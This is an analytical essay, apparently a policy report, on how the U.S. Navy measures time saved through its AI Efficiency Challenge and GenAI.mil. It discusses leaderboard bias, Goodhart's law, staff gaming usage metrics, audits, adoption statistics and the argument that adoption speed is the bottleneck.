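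When the U.S. Navy announced its data and AI strategy in July 2026, it promised that efficiencies would return "time, funding, and personnel" to mission priorities. Staff can redirect the time they save without any decision from headquarters, but returning funding or personnel requires someone to cut a budget or move a post, and the people who lose the money or the post will usually object.

### The Navy's broader measures

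The department had broader measures than hours saved before the challenge began. In April 2024 it released a memo on the World Class Alignment Metrics, a set of five measures for judging spending on information technology, as Edwards (2024) reported in *Navy Seeks to Improve IT Investment Evaluation With New Memo*. Fanelli, then acting chief technology officer, signed that memo too. Fanelli, Klein and Schweitzer (2025), in *Crossing the Valley of Death Faster and More Often with Bigger Outcomes*, defined the five measures roughly as follows:

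- time lost: how long customers wait for IT services
- operational resilience: whether services keep running through unexpected disruptions
- customer satisfaction: how comfortable people are with the services they have
- cost per user: total IT costs divided by the number of users
- adaptability and mobility: how long it takes to change a service or deliver a new one

Time lost measures time spent waiting, not working, so it isn't the reverse of time saved. If the invented purchase were a request for an IT service, the challenge would record a 75% saving, while this metric would show an improvement of less than 4%. The other measures would reveal problems that the challenge doesn't record, such as a chatbot that stops working when a ship loses its connection. However, cost per user falls whenever more people log in, even if the new users get nothing done. If a $30 million system goes from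 100,000 users to 300,000, the cost per user drops from $300 to $100.

The metrics are also part of the Innovation Adoption Kit, the department's methods for testing new technology, expanding what works and retiring what it replaces. An office measures its performance on the five metrics before and after a pilot. The kit also sorts technology into "horizons", from ideas under evaluation to systems due for retirement. By April 2026 GenAI.mil had reached Horizon 1, the category for tools that are ready for wider use or already in regular use. Fanelli said at the time that the Navy had recorded hundreds of use cases for it, according to MeriTalk.

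Fanelli and colleagues reported that one office using the kit ran 21 pilots and finished them "105 times faster" than with traditional methods, with outcomes 25 times greater. The results section doesn't show how they calculated either figure. Awarding a contract took four weeks or less, down from six to nine months, which is roughly six to ten times faster, so the 105 must refer to something else. Each award involved five people, down from between ten and 15. That reduction is probably the most instructive change, because having fewer people handle each file shortens the wait. But Fanelli and colleagues were judging their own program, and they reported no comparison with offices that didn't use the kit.

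The July 2026 strategy, which was released on June 15 according to MeriTalk, goes further in looking for bottlenecks. It divides the path from raw data to battlefield results into five stages: collecting data, moving it, classifying it and controlling access, analyzing it, and testing and using the results. Each stage depends on the one before, so the Navy can use the sequence to find where delays occur, according to MeriTalk. If a ship's data takes ten days to arrive, an analyst who uses AI to halve the time spent on a forecast will barely reduce the total time. A new team is supposed to start reporting performance in the first quarter of fiscal 2027 (October to December 2026).

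Fanelli told GovCIO Media & Research that the strategy was guidance to "stop focusing on the activity only" and connect everything to an outcome. By that standard, the hours on the scoreboard still measure activity. The Navy could connect those hours to an outcome by asking the top entrants which larger process their task belongs to, and timing that process as well.

### Comparing commands that start at different times

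To find out whether AI makes commands more productive, the Navy could introduce it in some commands earlier than in others. Everyone already has GenAI.mil, but the Navy could stagger the introduction of a particular use case and the training for it. Suppose Naval Surface Force Atlantic has a new AI method for handling purchases. It could draw lots among its 77 ships so that half start in January and the rest in July. No ship would have to go without the method for long.

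The outcome should be something the Navy already records, such as the number of days from request to delivery. Suppose the average wait on the early ships falls from 20 days to 15 in the first half of the year. On the late ships, which don't yet have the method, it falls from 21 days to 19, because a supplier has improved its service. The effect of the AI method is the difference between the two changes:

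(15 − 20) − (19 − 21) = −5 + 2 = −3 days

If the Navy had compared only the early ships before and after, it would have credited AI with five days. Economists use the name difference-in-differences for comparing the two groups' changes, and Humlum and Vestergaard used this method. It assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without AI. The Navy could partly check this by seeing whether the two groups' waiting times had moved together over the previous year.

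Drawing lots matters because eager commands differ from reluctant ones. The Danish workers who used chatbots with their employers' encouragement earned about 9% more than similar non-users, but they already earned more before chatbots arrived. If captains could volunteer for the January group, the best-run ships might all start early, and they might have improved faster anyway. The Navy should also draw lots separately within each class of ship and among ships with similar deployment schedules, since a destroyer at sea and one in a shipyard buy very different things.

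The number of ships limits what such a trial can detect, however many sailors take part. If the change in waiting time typically varies by four days from ship to ship, the trial needs about 28 ships in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-day effect. Naval Surface Force Atlantic has enough for that, but it would need about 250 in each group to detect a one-day effect. Six months may also be too short if crews are still learning the method.

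Crews talk to each other, and the challenge encourages them to share what works. If the late ships copy the method in March, the difference between the groups will shrink and AI will look less useful than it is. AI could also look more useful than it is. If the early ships send twice as many files to the same lawyer ashore, both groups will wait longer, and subtracting one group's change from the other's will hide the delay, so the Navy would have to time the lawyer's office as well.

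## Competition, rewards and the scoreboard

The Navy wants the AI Efficiency Challenge to find good uses of AI that other commands can copy and to measure how much time AI saves. A contest is much better at finding ideas than at measuring an average, because a few very good entries are enough for the search to succeed, while an accurate average must also include ordinary and disappointing results.

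The Navy's Big Ideas Challenge is meant only to find good ideas. Rodriguez reported in *From the Fleet, For the Future* (2026) that a panel of experts and senior leaders evaluated this year's proposals, and that Vice Adm. Mike Vernazza, who commands Naval Information Forces, picked four winners. The contest served its purpose even if all the other proposals were useless. The four winners are clearly not a fair sample of ideas in the Navy, but readers can easily mistake a scoreboard of hours saved for a fair sample of results.

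### A thousand equal entrants

Suppose 1,000 people enter the challenge, and AI truly saves each of them exactly 10 hours a month. They measure honestly but imprecisely. Their errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a standard deviation of 5 hours, so about two thirds of them report between 5 and 15 hours. Somebody still comes top. In 1,000 draws from a normal distribution, the largest is on average about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean:

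top report ≈ 10 + 3.24 × 5 ≈ 26 hours

The winner saved no more time than anyone else, and the winning score overstates the time saved by 16 hours even though nobody cheated. The top score would rise with the number of entrants, from about 22.5 hours with 100 to 29 with 10,000, so a higher winning score next year might only mean that more people had entered.

By contrast, the average of all 1,000 reports would almost certainly fall within about 0.3 hours of the true figure of 10. But this assumes that people with poor results also reported them, and that errors were as often too low as too high. Even then, the average would describe only the entrants. If they came from a group of 10,000 AI users, and the 9,000 who didn't enter saved 2 hours each, the average for the whole group would be 2.8 hours.

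The same contest works well as a search when true savings also vary. Suppose they have a standard deviation of 5 hours around the average of 10. The top report is then about 33 hours. Half of the variation in the reports comes from real differences and half from error, so the best estimate of the winner's true saving is the average plus half of the 23-hour lead, or about 21.5 hours. The score is still more than 11 hours too high, but the winner saves over twice as much as the average entrant, and other commands would be right to copy the method.

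The Navy can't tell from the scoreboard alone whether the top entrants are good or lucky, but timing the top ten again would help. If all the entrants are equal, the top ten's average should fall from about 23 hours to 10. If they differ as in the second example, it should fall from about 29 to 19.

### The Marine Corps model

According to SIGNAL Media, the March memo compares the challenge to the Marine Corps' "innovation challenges program". The closest match among announced programs is the USMC Innovation Challenge, a permanent program that opened in September 2025. Its rules appear in the Marine Corps' *Announcement of the United States Marine Corps (USMC) Innovation Challenge* (2025).

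Active-duty Marines, reservists on duty and civilian employees may enter, alone or in teams. Commanders and their staffs post problems on an online portal, and entrants build solutions. A team can have a sponsor, who must be a commander or a staff member of at least the rank of major, master sergeant or first sergeant. The sponsor argues for the project and tells the team which features would make it usable. Entrants may work on their projects during duty hours with government equipment, and the Marine Corps owns whatever they make.

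The USMC Innovation Council assesses the finished projects and gives priority to those that have a sponsor and fit the current "Innovation Campaign", or theme. The first theme was Microsoft's Power Platform, a set of tools for building apps, charts and automated processes with little programming. The Marine Corps named this round's winners in its *Annoucement of the Results of the First USMC Innovation Challenge* (2026), signed on August 28.

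| Winner | Tool | Award |
|---|---|---|
| Capt. Robert Werner | OverSight, which picks out problems in equipment records | $1,000 and an endorsement letter |
| Sgt. Jalen Taite | A dashboard of training statistics | $450 and an endorsement letter |
| Sgt. Blake Owen | DutyNext, which draws up duty rosters | Endorsement letter |
| Team iMPACT | SourceIt, which matches planned exercises with available people and equipment | Endorsement letter |

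A fifth entry, Chief Warrant Officer Brandon Russell's automated readiness briefing, earned a "notable achievement" and a letter. The letters go to each Marine's chain of command, which can then consider awarding a medal, and that may matter more than $450 to someone seeking promotion.

The council judged the entries on technical accomplishment, reach and fit with the theme. The round wasn't about generative AI, and the Marine Corps published no figures for hours saved by any entry. The round is therefore a precedent for using a contest to find tools, but not for ranking people by time saved. The prizes totaled $1,450, or 29 hours of work at the $50 an hour assumed earlier for a petty officer's time. A roster app used by a few dozen units could save that many hours in a month, although building and judging the entries also took time.

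The sponsors are probably the best part of the design, because a sponsor has a real problem, has asked for the tool and will notice if it doesn't work. Published accounts of the AI Efficiency Challenge mention no such sponsors, so an entrant may save hours on something nobody else wants.

It is also possible that the Navy modeled its contest on the Marine Corps' earlier "seasonal challenges", which the Corps mentioned but did not describe. When Wagner and Fanelli wrote the March memo, the permanent challenge was six months old and had no announced winners. In June, two months before its results came out, GovCIO Media & Research wrote that the Navy had modeled its contest on "successful" Marine Corps programs. That description would fit the seasonal contests better.

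Marine Corps contests have since moved closer to the subject of the Navy's challenge. A hackathon was scheduled for late October at the Naval Postgraduate School, where one group would build AI agents on GenAI.mil, according to the U.S. Marine Corps' *Calling Message for Convening of a United States Marine Corps* (2026). Agents are systems that carry out a series of steps for a user. The judges would see the results on the fourth day, before anyone could have used them in regular work. The awards carried no money.

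### Structured challenges

The Marine Corps cites a May 2024 Navy memo on "structured challenges", which Fanelli signed, in both of its announcements about the Innovation Challenge. Vincent explains in *Navy moves to upsurge innovation challenges, hackathons* that the term covers hackathons and similar events, usually lasting several days, in which people compete and cooperate to build or improve software quickly.

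Fanelli told the department to use contests more widely to solve specific problems or explore new solutions, according to Defense One's *The Navy wants to crowdsource innovation* (2024). One of his examples was an "Innovation Olympics", in which a command challenged people to improve everyday work with Power Platform tools. He advised organizers to offer prizes where possible and to keep detailed records in one place so others could learn from them.

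ExecutiveGov's *Justin Fanelli Issues Memo on DON's Structured Challenges Approach* reports that the memo sets out three steps (plan, execute and follow up) and recommends considering the World Class Alignment Metrics, the department's five measures for IT spending, when judging results. In 2024, Fanelli therefore recommended broader measures for contests than the one number that decides recognition under the March memo.

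### Goodhart's law

Choosing one number creates the problem known as Goodhart's law. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) gives the usual wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The economist Charles Goodhart originally said, in 1975, that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control. In practice, a measure used as a target often gets worse without becoming useless, and how much worse depends on how people can raise it.

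*Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four ways this happens. One of them, "regressional Goodhart", explains the result with the thousand equal entrants. When a score only partly reflects what people care about, choosing the highest score also tends to select a large error. This happens even when entrants are honest, and the Navy can correct for it by shrinking the top scores toward the average, as in the second example.

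That correction works because the errors in the example are normally distributed. The damage can be much greater when a few errors are extreme, according to *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024). Choosing the highest scores can then lead to worse results than choosing less strictly. Suppose ten of the 1,000 entrants type minutes into a box meant for hours. A saving of 10 hours becomes 600, and these ten people take the top ten places. Those places no longer identify the best ideas, even though 99% of the entries are fine. A portal could catch this mistake by rejecting any figure larger than the number of working hours in a month.

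Entrants can also raise their scores on purpose, and the four steps leave them several ways to do it.

An overstated baseline exaggerates the time saved, as it did for the petty officer's report. An entrant could inflate the baseline without recording a false time by working slowly during the first timing, and a supervisor watching the clock might not notice.

An entrant can report a larger percentage saving by entering only part of a task. Suppose the petty officer's report takes 120 minutes by hand, with 30 for gathering readings, 70 for drafting and 20 for formatting. With AI, gathering still takes 30 minutes, but drafting takes 10 and formatting 5, a saving of 62.5%. If the petty officer enters only the drafting, the saving is 86%. If the scoreboard ranks people by total hours saved, splitting the task doesn't help by itself, but it lets an entrant leave out the parts that got slower,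 such as checking. Two people who share a report could also each claim the full 60 hours a year.

An office can score well by automating work it should drop, because a wasteful procedure has a long baseline. Suppose two offices both now produce a report in 45 minutes with AI. The first used to take 120 minutes. The second took 60, because it had already cut some pointless sections last year. The first office claims savings of 75 minutes per report and the second claims 15, although they now work equally fast.

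### Companies that counted AI use

In 2026 employees at several technology companies competed on AI use, measured in tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models read and write. At Meta, an employee built a leaderboard called "Claudeonomics", which showed the top 250 users and gave them titles such as "Token Legend", according to Munis (2026). It recorded more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, or roughly 700 million for each of the company's 85,000 employees.

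Amazon employees reportedly ran an internal AI tool on trivial tasks to climb a similar leaderboard (Roytburg, 2026, *'That doesn't sound very healthy'*). Amazon had told them token counts wouldn't affect their performance reviews, but some suspected managers were watching anyway. Amazon later closed the leaderboard, saying it had achieved its purpose of encouraging AI use. Several employees told 404 Media they suspected it was because of cheating and waste, and some admitted to cheating. One had done so after managers complained that the employee wasn't using AI enough.

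By July tokenmaxxing was fading because bills were rising faster than productivity, according to ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI 'tokenmaxxing' fades* (2026). One consultant gave the example of $200 a month for each of 20,000 developers, or $4 million a month.

The Navy's measure, time saved, is better than token use because it is a benefit rather than a cost. Fortune (2026) reported that the chief executive of Cognition, which sells an AI coding agent, proposed going further and ranking people by how much they produce. But entrants report their own time savings, whereas computers count tokens automatically. A Navy entrant could cheat by typing a larger number, without having to run the tool as an Amazon employee did.

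The most detailed evidence comes from a medical-device company in China. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) draws on the text and time of every query that the company's staff sent to an internal AI assistant. In the first month, only 14.8% of employees tried the assistant. The company then required about 5,000 people to send at least 200 queries a month, with fines for repeated failure. Three months later, 59.1% had used it at least once.

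Much of the use was for show. Of the people who used the assistant, 12% sent exactly 200 queries in a month and 95% sent no more than 220. Activity more than doubled in the last working days before the deadline. About 31% of the queries repeated an earlier one or were unrelated to work.

After employees complained, headquarters halved the target to 100. Branches told their staff at different times, so Gong and colleagues could compare branches that had switched with those that hadn't. The lower target cut use by about 29 queries per person per month. About 26 of those were repeated or off-task, and the change in useful queries was too small to distinguish from zero. Monthly sales per salesperson rose by 7%. The sales figures cover only eight branches, and the researchers couldn't tell whether salespeople gained from spending less time on pointless queries or from using AI better.

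The Navy should expect less of this, because its contest is voluntary and the company's quota was compulsory and backed by fines. The company's experience also supports part of the Navy's approach, since the quota got people to try a tool they had ignored. But it is also a reason not to judge success by use alone, for example by Fanelli's figure that the Department of the Navy leads the Pentagon in GenAI.mil use per person.

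### False reporting in the military

Military staff have particular experience with numbers that headquarters wants to see. For *Lying to Ourselves* (2015), Wong and Gerras, two former Army officers working at the Army War College, interviewed scores of officers, mostly from the Army but also some Marine captains. They concluded that false reporting was common and that many officers no longer saw it as a moral question.

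The main cause was an impossible workload. A 2002 study had counted 297 days of compulsory training that company commanders had to fit into 256 available days. Officers could rarely admit that they hadn't done it all, so they "pencil-whipped" it, or reported it as done. A captain described squads in which the smartest soldier took an online course nine times so that all nine members had a certificate. Another had reported for months that 90% of the unit's vehicles were ready, knowing that they would break down if anyone moved them. Pentagon staff officers said they didn't believe the data they received.

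Two of the study's explanations seem relevant to the scoreboard. Officers felt pressure from their peers, because a commander who truthfully reported 85% would stand out when everybody else claimed 100%. Lying was also easier at a distance. An officer who would never mislead a superior face to face might do so on a form, which is what the Navy's portal uses.

Wong and Gerras did not measure how often officers lied, and they did not interview a random sample. The biggest difference from the AI Efficiency Challenge is that officers had to report on their training, while the Challenge is voluntary, so people with nothing to report can stay out of it. That would change if commands began asking each division for two entries a month. A chief with a busy crew and no good use for AI would then be in much the same position as the Army captains, and would probably enter a plausible number.

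### Reasons to hide a saving

Some people have the opposite incentive, to underreport the time AI saves them. Gong and colleagues list fear for one's job among the reasons workers hold back from AI, and the job cuts of 2025 gave the Navy's civilian employees new reason for that fear. If five civilians in an office each report saving eight hours a week, the total is 40 hours, or one full-time job, so they might reasonably prefer not to report it. Sailors and Marines have less reason to fear dismissal, but someone who reports 60 free hours a year may receive another duty to fill them.

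The Navy could promise not to use challenge entries to cut posts. Published accounts mention no such promise, and it would fit poorly with the July strategy's aim of freeing up funding and personnel. There is no public evidence that Navy staff are hiding savings, but such evidence would be hard to find.

People may also hide AI use because they worry about how it looks. In Almog's *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), 450 freelance workers sorted images with AI recommendations, hoping that an evaluator would pick them for better-paid work. When the evaluator could see only their accuracy, workers switched to the AI's answer in 30.5% of cases. When the evaluator could also see how often they switched, the figure fell to 26.2%, and accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. The workers knew the evaluator was supposed to care only about accuracy.

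Their worry was justified. When Almog let returning workers rate each other, they penalized three extra uses of the AI's advice slightly more than one wrong answer. Atlassian, a software company, found a similar stigma in an experiment with nearly 1,000 office workers. The workers were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend an imaginary colleague for a prominent project if that colleague had disclosed using AI, even though the work was identical.

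Neither experiment involved the military, and the recommendations in Almog's experiment came from an image classifier, not a chatbot. But they suggest that the challenge has a benefit separate from measurement, because sailors who see a senior chief praised for using AI have less reason to hide their own use.

### Whether a contest spreads useful habits

Fanelli defends the challenge mainly in human terms. He talks about ownership and about making the "mavericks" visible, and he told SIGNAL Media that "talent feels like it has a home". In the March memo, he and Wagner also treat speed as a matter of national security.

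The argument for a scoreboard is strong when the goal is to spread ideas, because copying a good method matters much more than scoring it exactly. Suppose a winner claims to save 26 hours a month but really saves 20. If 50 other people copy the method and each saves half as much, together they save 500 hours a month, so the six-hour error hardly matters. Without a scoreboard, a good method in one squadron might never reach a squadron on the other coast.

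Research on peer influence supports at least part of this. In a study at Microsoft, developers had 54% higher odds of trying an AI coding tool if at least a quarter of the colleagues who reviewed their code had recently used it, according to Henley. A manager's visible use raised the odds by 82%, LeadDev reported. The increases in probability are smaller. If 20% of developers would have tried the tool anyway, the share would rise to about 28% and 31%, respectively.

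The study found a much weaker effect on whether people kept using a tool than on whether they tried it. Daniel Russo, a software engineering researcher at Aalborg University, told LeadDev, "Trying is social; staying is about fit". A yeoman may try a method because a respected chief uses it, then drop it a week later because it doesn't suit the ship's forms. Colleagues also tend to do similar work, so some of them may have found the same tool useful without influencing each other.

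None of these studies tested a contest like the Navy's, but they make it likely that public examples, especially from leaders, get more people to try GenAI.mil. It is uncertain whether a ranking does more good than the examples alone. The Navy could publish the ten best methods each month without ranking anyone. This would keep most of the benefit and remove much of the temptation to inflate figures, but the contest would be somewhat less exciting and might lose some entries from people who like to win.

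### Auditing a random sample

If the Navy keeps the scoreboard, it could check a random sample of entries. Wong and Gerras recommended "sampling or auditing" in place of many of the signatures the Army demands from officers. An audit would also let the Navy estimate how far the reported total is from the truth, which it can't do from signatures.

Suppose 1,000 entries claim to save an average of 10 hours a month each, for a total of 10,000 hours. Each month the Navy picks 50 at random, and someone from another command times the task again with and without AI, including the time spent checking. The audited savings average 4 hours less than the claims, so the best estimate of the true total is 6,000 hours. If the gap between claim and audit typically varies by 5 hours from one entry to the next, the margin of error on that average is about 1.4 hours per entry, and the true total is probably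 between 4,600 and 7,400 hours. At four hours each, the audits would take 200 hours a month.

Auditing might also discourage exaggeration. Each entry has a 5% chance of being drawn, so someone who submits an inflated figure every month for a year has a 46% chance of being audited at least once. The penalty could be as mild as replacing the claimed figure on the scoreboard with the audited one.

Auditors should be slow to accuse anyone. People work at different speeds, so a single entry can fail a second timing for innocent reasons, even though the average over 50 entries is informative. Auditors should be especially careful with high scores because the leaders, like the equal entrants, would score lower on a second timing even if nobody had lied. The Navy should still time the leaders again before awarding prizes, but keep those results out of the random sample, because they would make the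 typical entry look more exaggerated than it is.

Even a perfect audit of entries leaves out everyone who didn't enter, so the Navy would have to sample from all GenAI.mil users to find the average saving. If monthly savings vary by 8 hours from person to person, timing 200 randomly chosen users on their ordinary work would give the average to within about 1.1 hours. Their names should stay off the scoreboard so that they lose nothing by reporting a low or negative figure.

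## The argument that adoption speed is the bottleneck

In the March memo, Wagner and Fanelli gave their reason for hurrying: "The bottleneck is no longer capability — it is adoption speed." They called it "a national security imperative" to learn and adapt to AI faster than the competition, according to GovCIO Media & Research. The published fragments contain this conclusion but little of the reasoning behind it. A full version of the argument needs five premises:

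1. Current models can already do much of the department's routine work.
2. Staff use them less than would pay off.
3. More use would bring real gains.
4. Measuring time savings, and competing over them, increases useful use.
5. Learning faster than rivals matters to national security.

If models can do the work, staff underuse them, and more use brings gains, then the Navy should encourage staff to use GenAI.mil. A contest makes sense only if competition also increases productive use. The national security argument depends on the claim about rivals. The Navy could therefore be right to promote AI even if paperwork has little to do with winning wars.

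### What current models can do

The case is strong for office work. OpenAI lists summarizing policy, reviewing contract documents and writing compliance checklists among the intended uses of its GenAI.mil model, and few people now doubt that a good chatbot can produce a usable first draft of any of these. *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites a person at OpenAI familiar with the matter, who said that the vast majority of military work is unclassified, routine and heavy on documents. That sounds like a sales estimate, but even the two to three hours a day that Hudgins, the officer quoted by AFCEA, attributed to routine administration is a lot of time.

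Two military technology officials gave a more mixed account in November 2026, though neither gave figures (Mitchell, 2026, *Where AI is — and isn’t — accelerating military missions today*). Keith Hardiman, the Air Force's deputy CIO, said AI had helped most by taking people off "non-value activities", and named personnel and logistics management as examples. Paul Damchik, a technical adviser to Army intelligence, said automated target recognition had "really earned its place" and had lifted a large burden from human analysts. But he said automated intelligence analysis "doesn't exist today", because AI can help analysts search and query data faster but can't yet replace their judgment.

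In the Navy, AI may be ready to summarize a ship's maintenance log but not to decide whether the ship can sail. Damchik may also have been judging weaker tools than a private company can buy. Intelligence analysts do much of their work on secret and top-secret networks, and as late as September a Pentagon official still described the spread of the newest models to those networks as a future step.

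A milder form of the same gap exists on GenAI.mil. When Wagner and Fanelli wrote that capability was no longer the bottleneck, the site offered only Gemini. It still lacks Anthropic's Claude, one of the strongest public models. The Pentagon had planned to add Claude. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Anthropic insisted on contract terms against mass surveillance of Americans and use in lethal autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon demanded access for any lawful purpose. ChatGPT Mil also launched with basic features, and the Pentagon said more would follow.

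This matters little to someone who wants help with a travel form, which any model on the site can provide, but it matters more for long jobs given to AI agents, where a somewhat weaker model may fail halfway. The memo's claim about capability is therefore most likely to hold for the short, common tasks that the challenge will probably attract.

#### When the satellite link drops

Ships are the hardest case. In *What a Destroyer XO Should Demand from Onboard AI in 2027* (July 2026), John Babick, a retired naval officer, says the executive officer (XO), a ship's second in command, should first demand that the software run entirely on the ship's own hardware. Bandwidth at sea is limited and unreliable even when there is no fighting. In a fight, an enemy may jam the link, or the captain may shut down transmissions so that the enemy can't use them to find the ship. The crew would then lose GenAI.mil,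 because it is a website.

Babick thinks AI could help a destroyer's crew by finding recurring faults in maintenance records, condensing 200 pages of logs so that the executive officer sees when two departments' problems are connected, retrieving approved procedures during a fire or flood, and supporting training. In each case he wants the software to show its sources, because a summary without them may have missed something important. He also warns that crews could forget how to work without AI, as many sailors lost the skill of navigating by the stars once they had GPS.

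Babick works for EdgeRunner and has a background in AI that runs on local devices. His main requirement favors the kind of AI he works on, but it is still sound. He agrees with the memo that model sophistication isn't decisive, but he thinks the deciding factor is "operational fit." He argues that a sailor at sea may be willing to use AI but have no dependable tool.

The Navy can fairly reply that most paperwork can wait until a ship's connection returns and many of its people work ashore. It also plans to start putting generative AI aboard ships by the first quarter of fiscal 2027, which ends on December 31, 2026, according to GovCIO Media & Research. Until those systems have kept working throughout a long deployment with poor communications, capability remains a bottleneck for ships at sea.

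### How many people use GenAI.mil

Reports on GenAI.mil often confuse people who have ever used it with people who use it every day. The confusion seems to come from Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, who said on June 12 that 1.5 million of the Pentagon's 3.5 million people were "using AI every day", according to DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026). The Next Web then reported 1.5 million "daily users". Eleven days after Michael spoke, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, or CDAO (2026), said more carefully that over 1.6 million people "have used" the site.

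James Mazol, a deputy under secretary, gave the clearest figures on September 22. According to Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*, he said that 1.7 million of the Pentagon's 3 million people had used GenAI.mil and that about half a million seemed to use generative AI "pretty much every day". Regular users are then about 29% of those who have tried the site and 17% of the workforce. (Officials give the size of the workforce as anything from 3 million to 3.5 million, so the share who have tried it is either 57% or 49%.)

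The number of prompts, or requests typed into the chatbots, offers a check. In May the site had 1.3 million users and had processed more than 57 million prompts, according to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026). That is about 44 prompts per user since December. It is also roughly 500,000 prompts per working day:

57 million prompts / about 113 working days ≈ 504,000

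If each person sent at least one prompt a day, at most about 500,000 people could have used the site on an average working day. If regular users sent five each, the number would be about 100,000. Michael's figure of 1.5 million daily users would have required a huge jump in use over the following three weeks. Mazol's figure of half a million is possible if use grew quickly over the summer, or if he was counting loosely.

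Agents show a similar pattern. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that staff had built 100,000 of them on the site by April, and the May figures include 870,000 agent sessions. That is an average of fewer than nine sessions per agent, so many of the agents were probably experiments that their makers soon dropped.

Growth in the total is harder to interpret. The site had 800,000 users by January 9 and 1.1 million by early February. Kelley (2026), in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*, reported nearly 1.7 million on July 2, and officials still cited 1.7 million in late September. This suggests that most people inclined to try the site had done so by midsummer, but a later figure conflicts with that total. Two days after Mazol spoke, Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported that weekly count from another senior official. Weekly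 users can't outnumber all users to date, so Mazol may have been quoting an old total that missed people drawn in by ChatGPT and Grok, or the weekly count may include some people twice.

The starting point is also uncertain. Michael said the Pentagon had 80,000 AI users in December 2025, but Mazol dated the same figure to the start of the second Trump administration, 11 months earlier. Those people were using older, in-house chatbots, so much of the growth from 80,000 reflects the arrival of a better tool that everyone could open. This supports Michael's view that people had wanted AI at work and couldn't get it.

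### Whether staff use it too little

A low rate of daily use doesn't prove that people use AI less than they should. Suppose a mechanic writes one short report a month and AI would save 15 minutes on each. The mechanic would save three hours in the first year, less than the four hours of training assumed earlier. The petty officer with a weekly report saves 32 hours and should learn the tool. The best rate of adoption is therefore below 100%, and nobody has published an estimate of it for the Navy.

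Michael said in June that 50,000 people had signed up for GenAI.mil training and that there was still a waiting list. That list is the best evidence of underuse. The people on it already want to learn, so more training places would probably speed up their adoption more than a scoreboard would.

Research on the rest of the government also suggests that slow adoption has causes an individual can't remove. Rogelberg cites a Brookings Institution study that attributes slow adoption in federal agencies to limited staff capacity, a risk-averse culture, trouble with procurement and funding, and low public trust in AI. A contest might help with the culture, but it can't provide software.

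Other Pentagon officials have named different bottlenecks. Cameron Stanley, the chief digital and AI officer, said in September that the rush to put AI into everything "scares me" because the Pentagon and industry lack the computing capacity for it. He wants staff to use models no larger than the job requires. Michael is also concerned about capacity, and the Pentagon has requested close to $30 billion for computing in fiscal 2027. Andrew Mapes, then Stanley's acting deputy, said that none of the department's AI would succeed "if we don't have our own data house in order", according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026).

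These warnings are more serious for agents and battlefield systems than for chatbots. Drafting a letter needs little computing power, and the petty officer can upload the pump readings before the Pentagon reorganizes its data. Still, the Navy's July strategy has separate goals for data, infrastructure, governance and the workforce. One target is to double the number of qualified data and AI engineers by the end of fiscal 2029, according to DefenseScoop's *SECNAV Hung Cao unveils plan for Navy* (2026). Hiring and training on that scale takes years, even if sailors adopt chatbots quickly.

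Much of the disagreement is about what "adoption speed" means. The memo is largely right if the term includes how fast headquarters approves models, connects data and pays for computing. But the challenge can affect only how fast individual sailors take up the tools they have, and the evidence that this is the bottleneck is much weaker.

### Whether the Navy leads in use per person

Fanelli gave no number to support his claim that the Department of the Navy leads in GenAI.mil use per person. The claim is plausible because by February the department had made GenAI.mil the mandated platform for all its users, according to DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil*. The Army also adopted the site but let its people keep some older AI tools.

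That difference makes the claim less impressive than it sounds. In the invented figures below, the Navy leads in use of GenAI.mil, but the Army leads in use of AI overall.

| | Army | Department of the Navy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Use GenAI.mil | 450 | 550 |
| Use only another AI tool | 150 | 10 |
| Use any AI tool | 600 (60%) | 560 (56%) |

On the other hand, thousands of sailors are at sea with poor connections at any given time, so a Navy lead would be a real achievement.

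To confirm the claim, the Pentagon would have to publish, for each military department and for the same month, how many people have access to GenAI.mil, how many used it at least once, how many used it on most working days, and how many prompts they sent. It would also need to say whether reservists and contractors count, since a group of 1,000 could fall from first place to second if it added 200 contractors who rarely log in. It should list use of other AI tools in a separate column.

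It is unclear whether the Pentagon will release these figures. In November it renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office, and experts urged it to give the public the kind of information the CDAO used to supply (Vincent, 2026, *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*).

### More use, more gain?

Even if staff do use AI too little, faster adoption helps only if the extra use makes them more productive. There is good evidence that AI improves productivity on single tasks, but little that it does so across whole organizations. The Danish researchers found no effect on pay or hours, but they couldn't measure output. Extra use is also likely to be worth less than existing use, because people tend to start with the tasks where AI helps most. If AI saves the petty officer 40 minutes on the best task, it may save only five on the fifth-best.

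The Pentagon's January strategy contains a good reply. In it, Hegseth wrote that becoming an AI-first force "requires more than integrating AI into existing workflows" (Department of War, 2026). He said staff should ask how they would have designed the work if today's AI had existed at the time, and then rebuild it that way. Redesign could produce much larger gains than faster typing. But the challenge measures improvements to existing workflows, so it may miss the redesign that Hegseth considers necessary.

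Hegseth also gave the strongest official argument for competing. He wrote that competition between small teams "with transparent metrics for results" drives the commercial AI industry, and that the Pentagon should copy it. The comparison is imperfect because a company that exaggerates its product's benefits eventually loses customers, and a Navy office that exaggerates its time savings has none to lose. The evidence on contests suggests that visible examples get people to try a tool, but that pressure to use it leads to a lot of pointless use.

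The strategy could add to that pressure. Hegseth ordered the CDAO to develop metrics for both "AI system usage" and "mission impact", and said they would be the main basis for funding decisions. Mission impact is much harder to measure than usage, so a program manager whose budget depends on both will do better by raising the number of log-ins, unless the people reading the figures also insist on seeing the impact.

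### Whether faster paperwork helps the Navy fight

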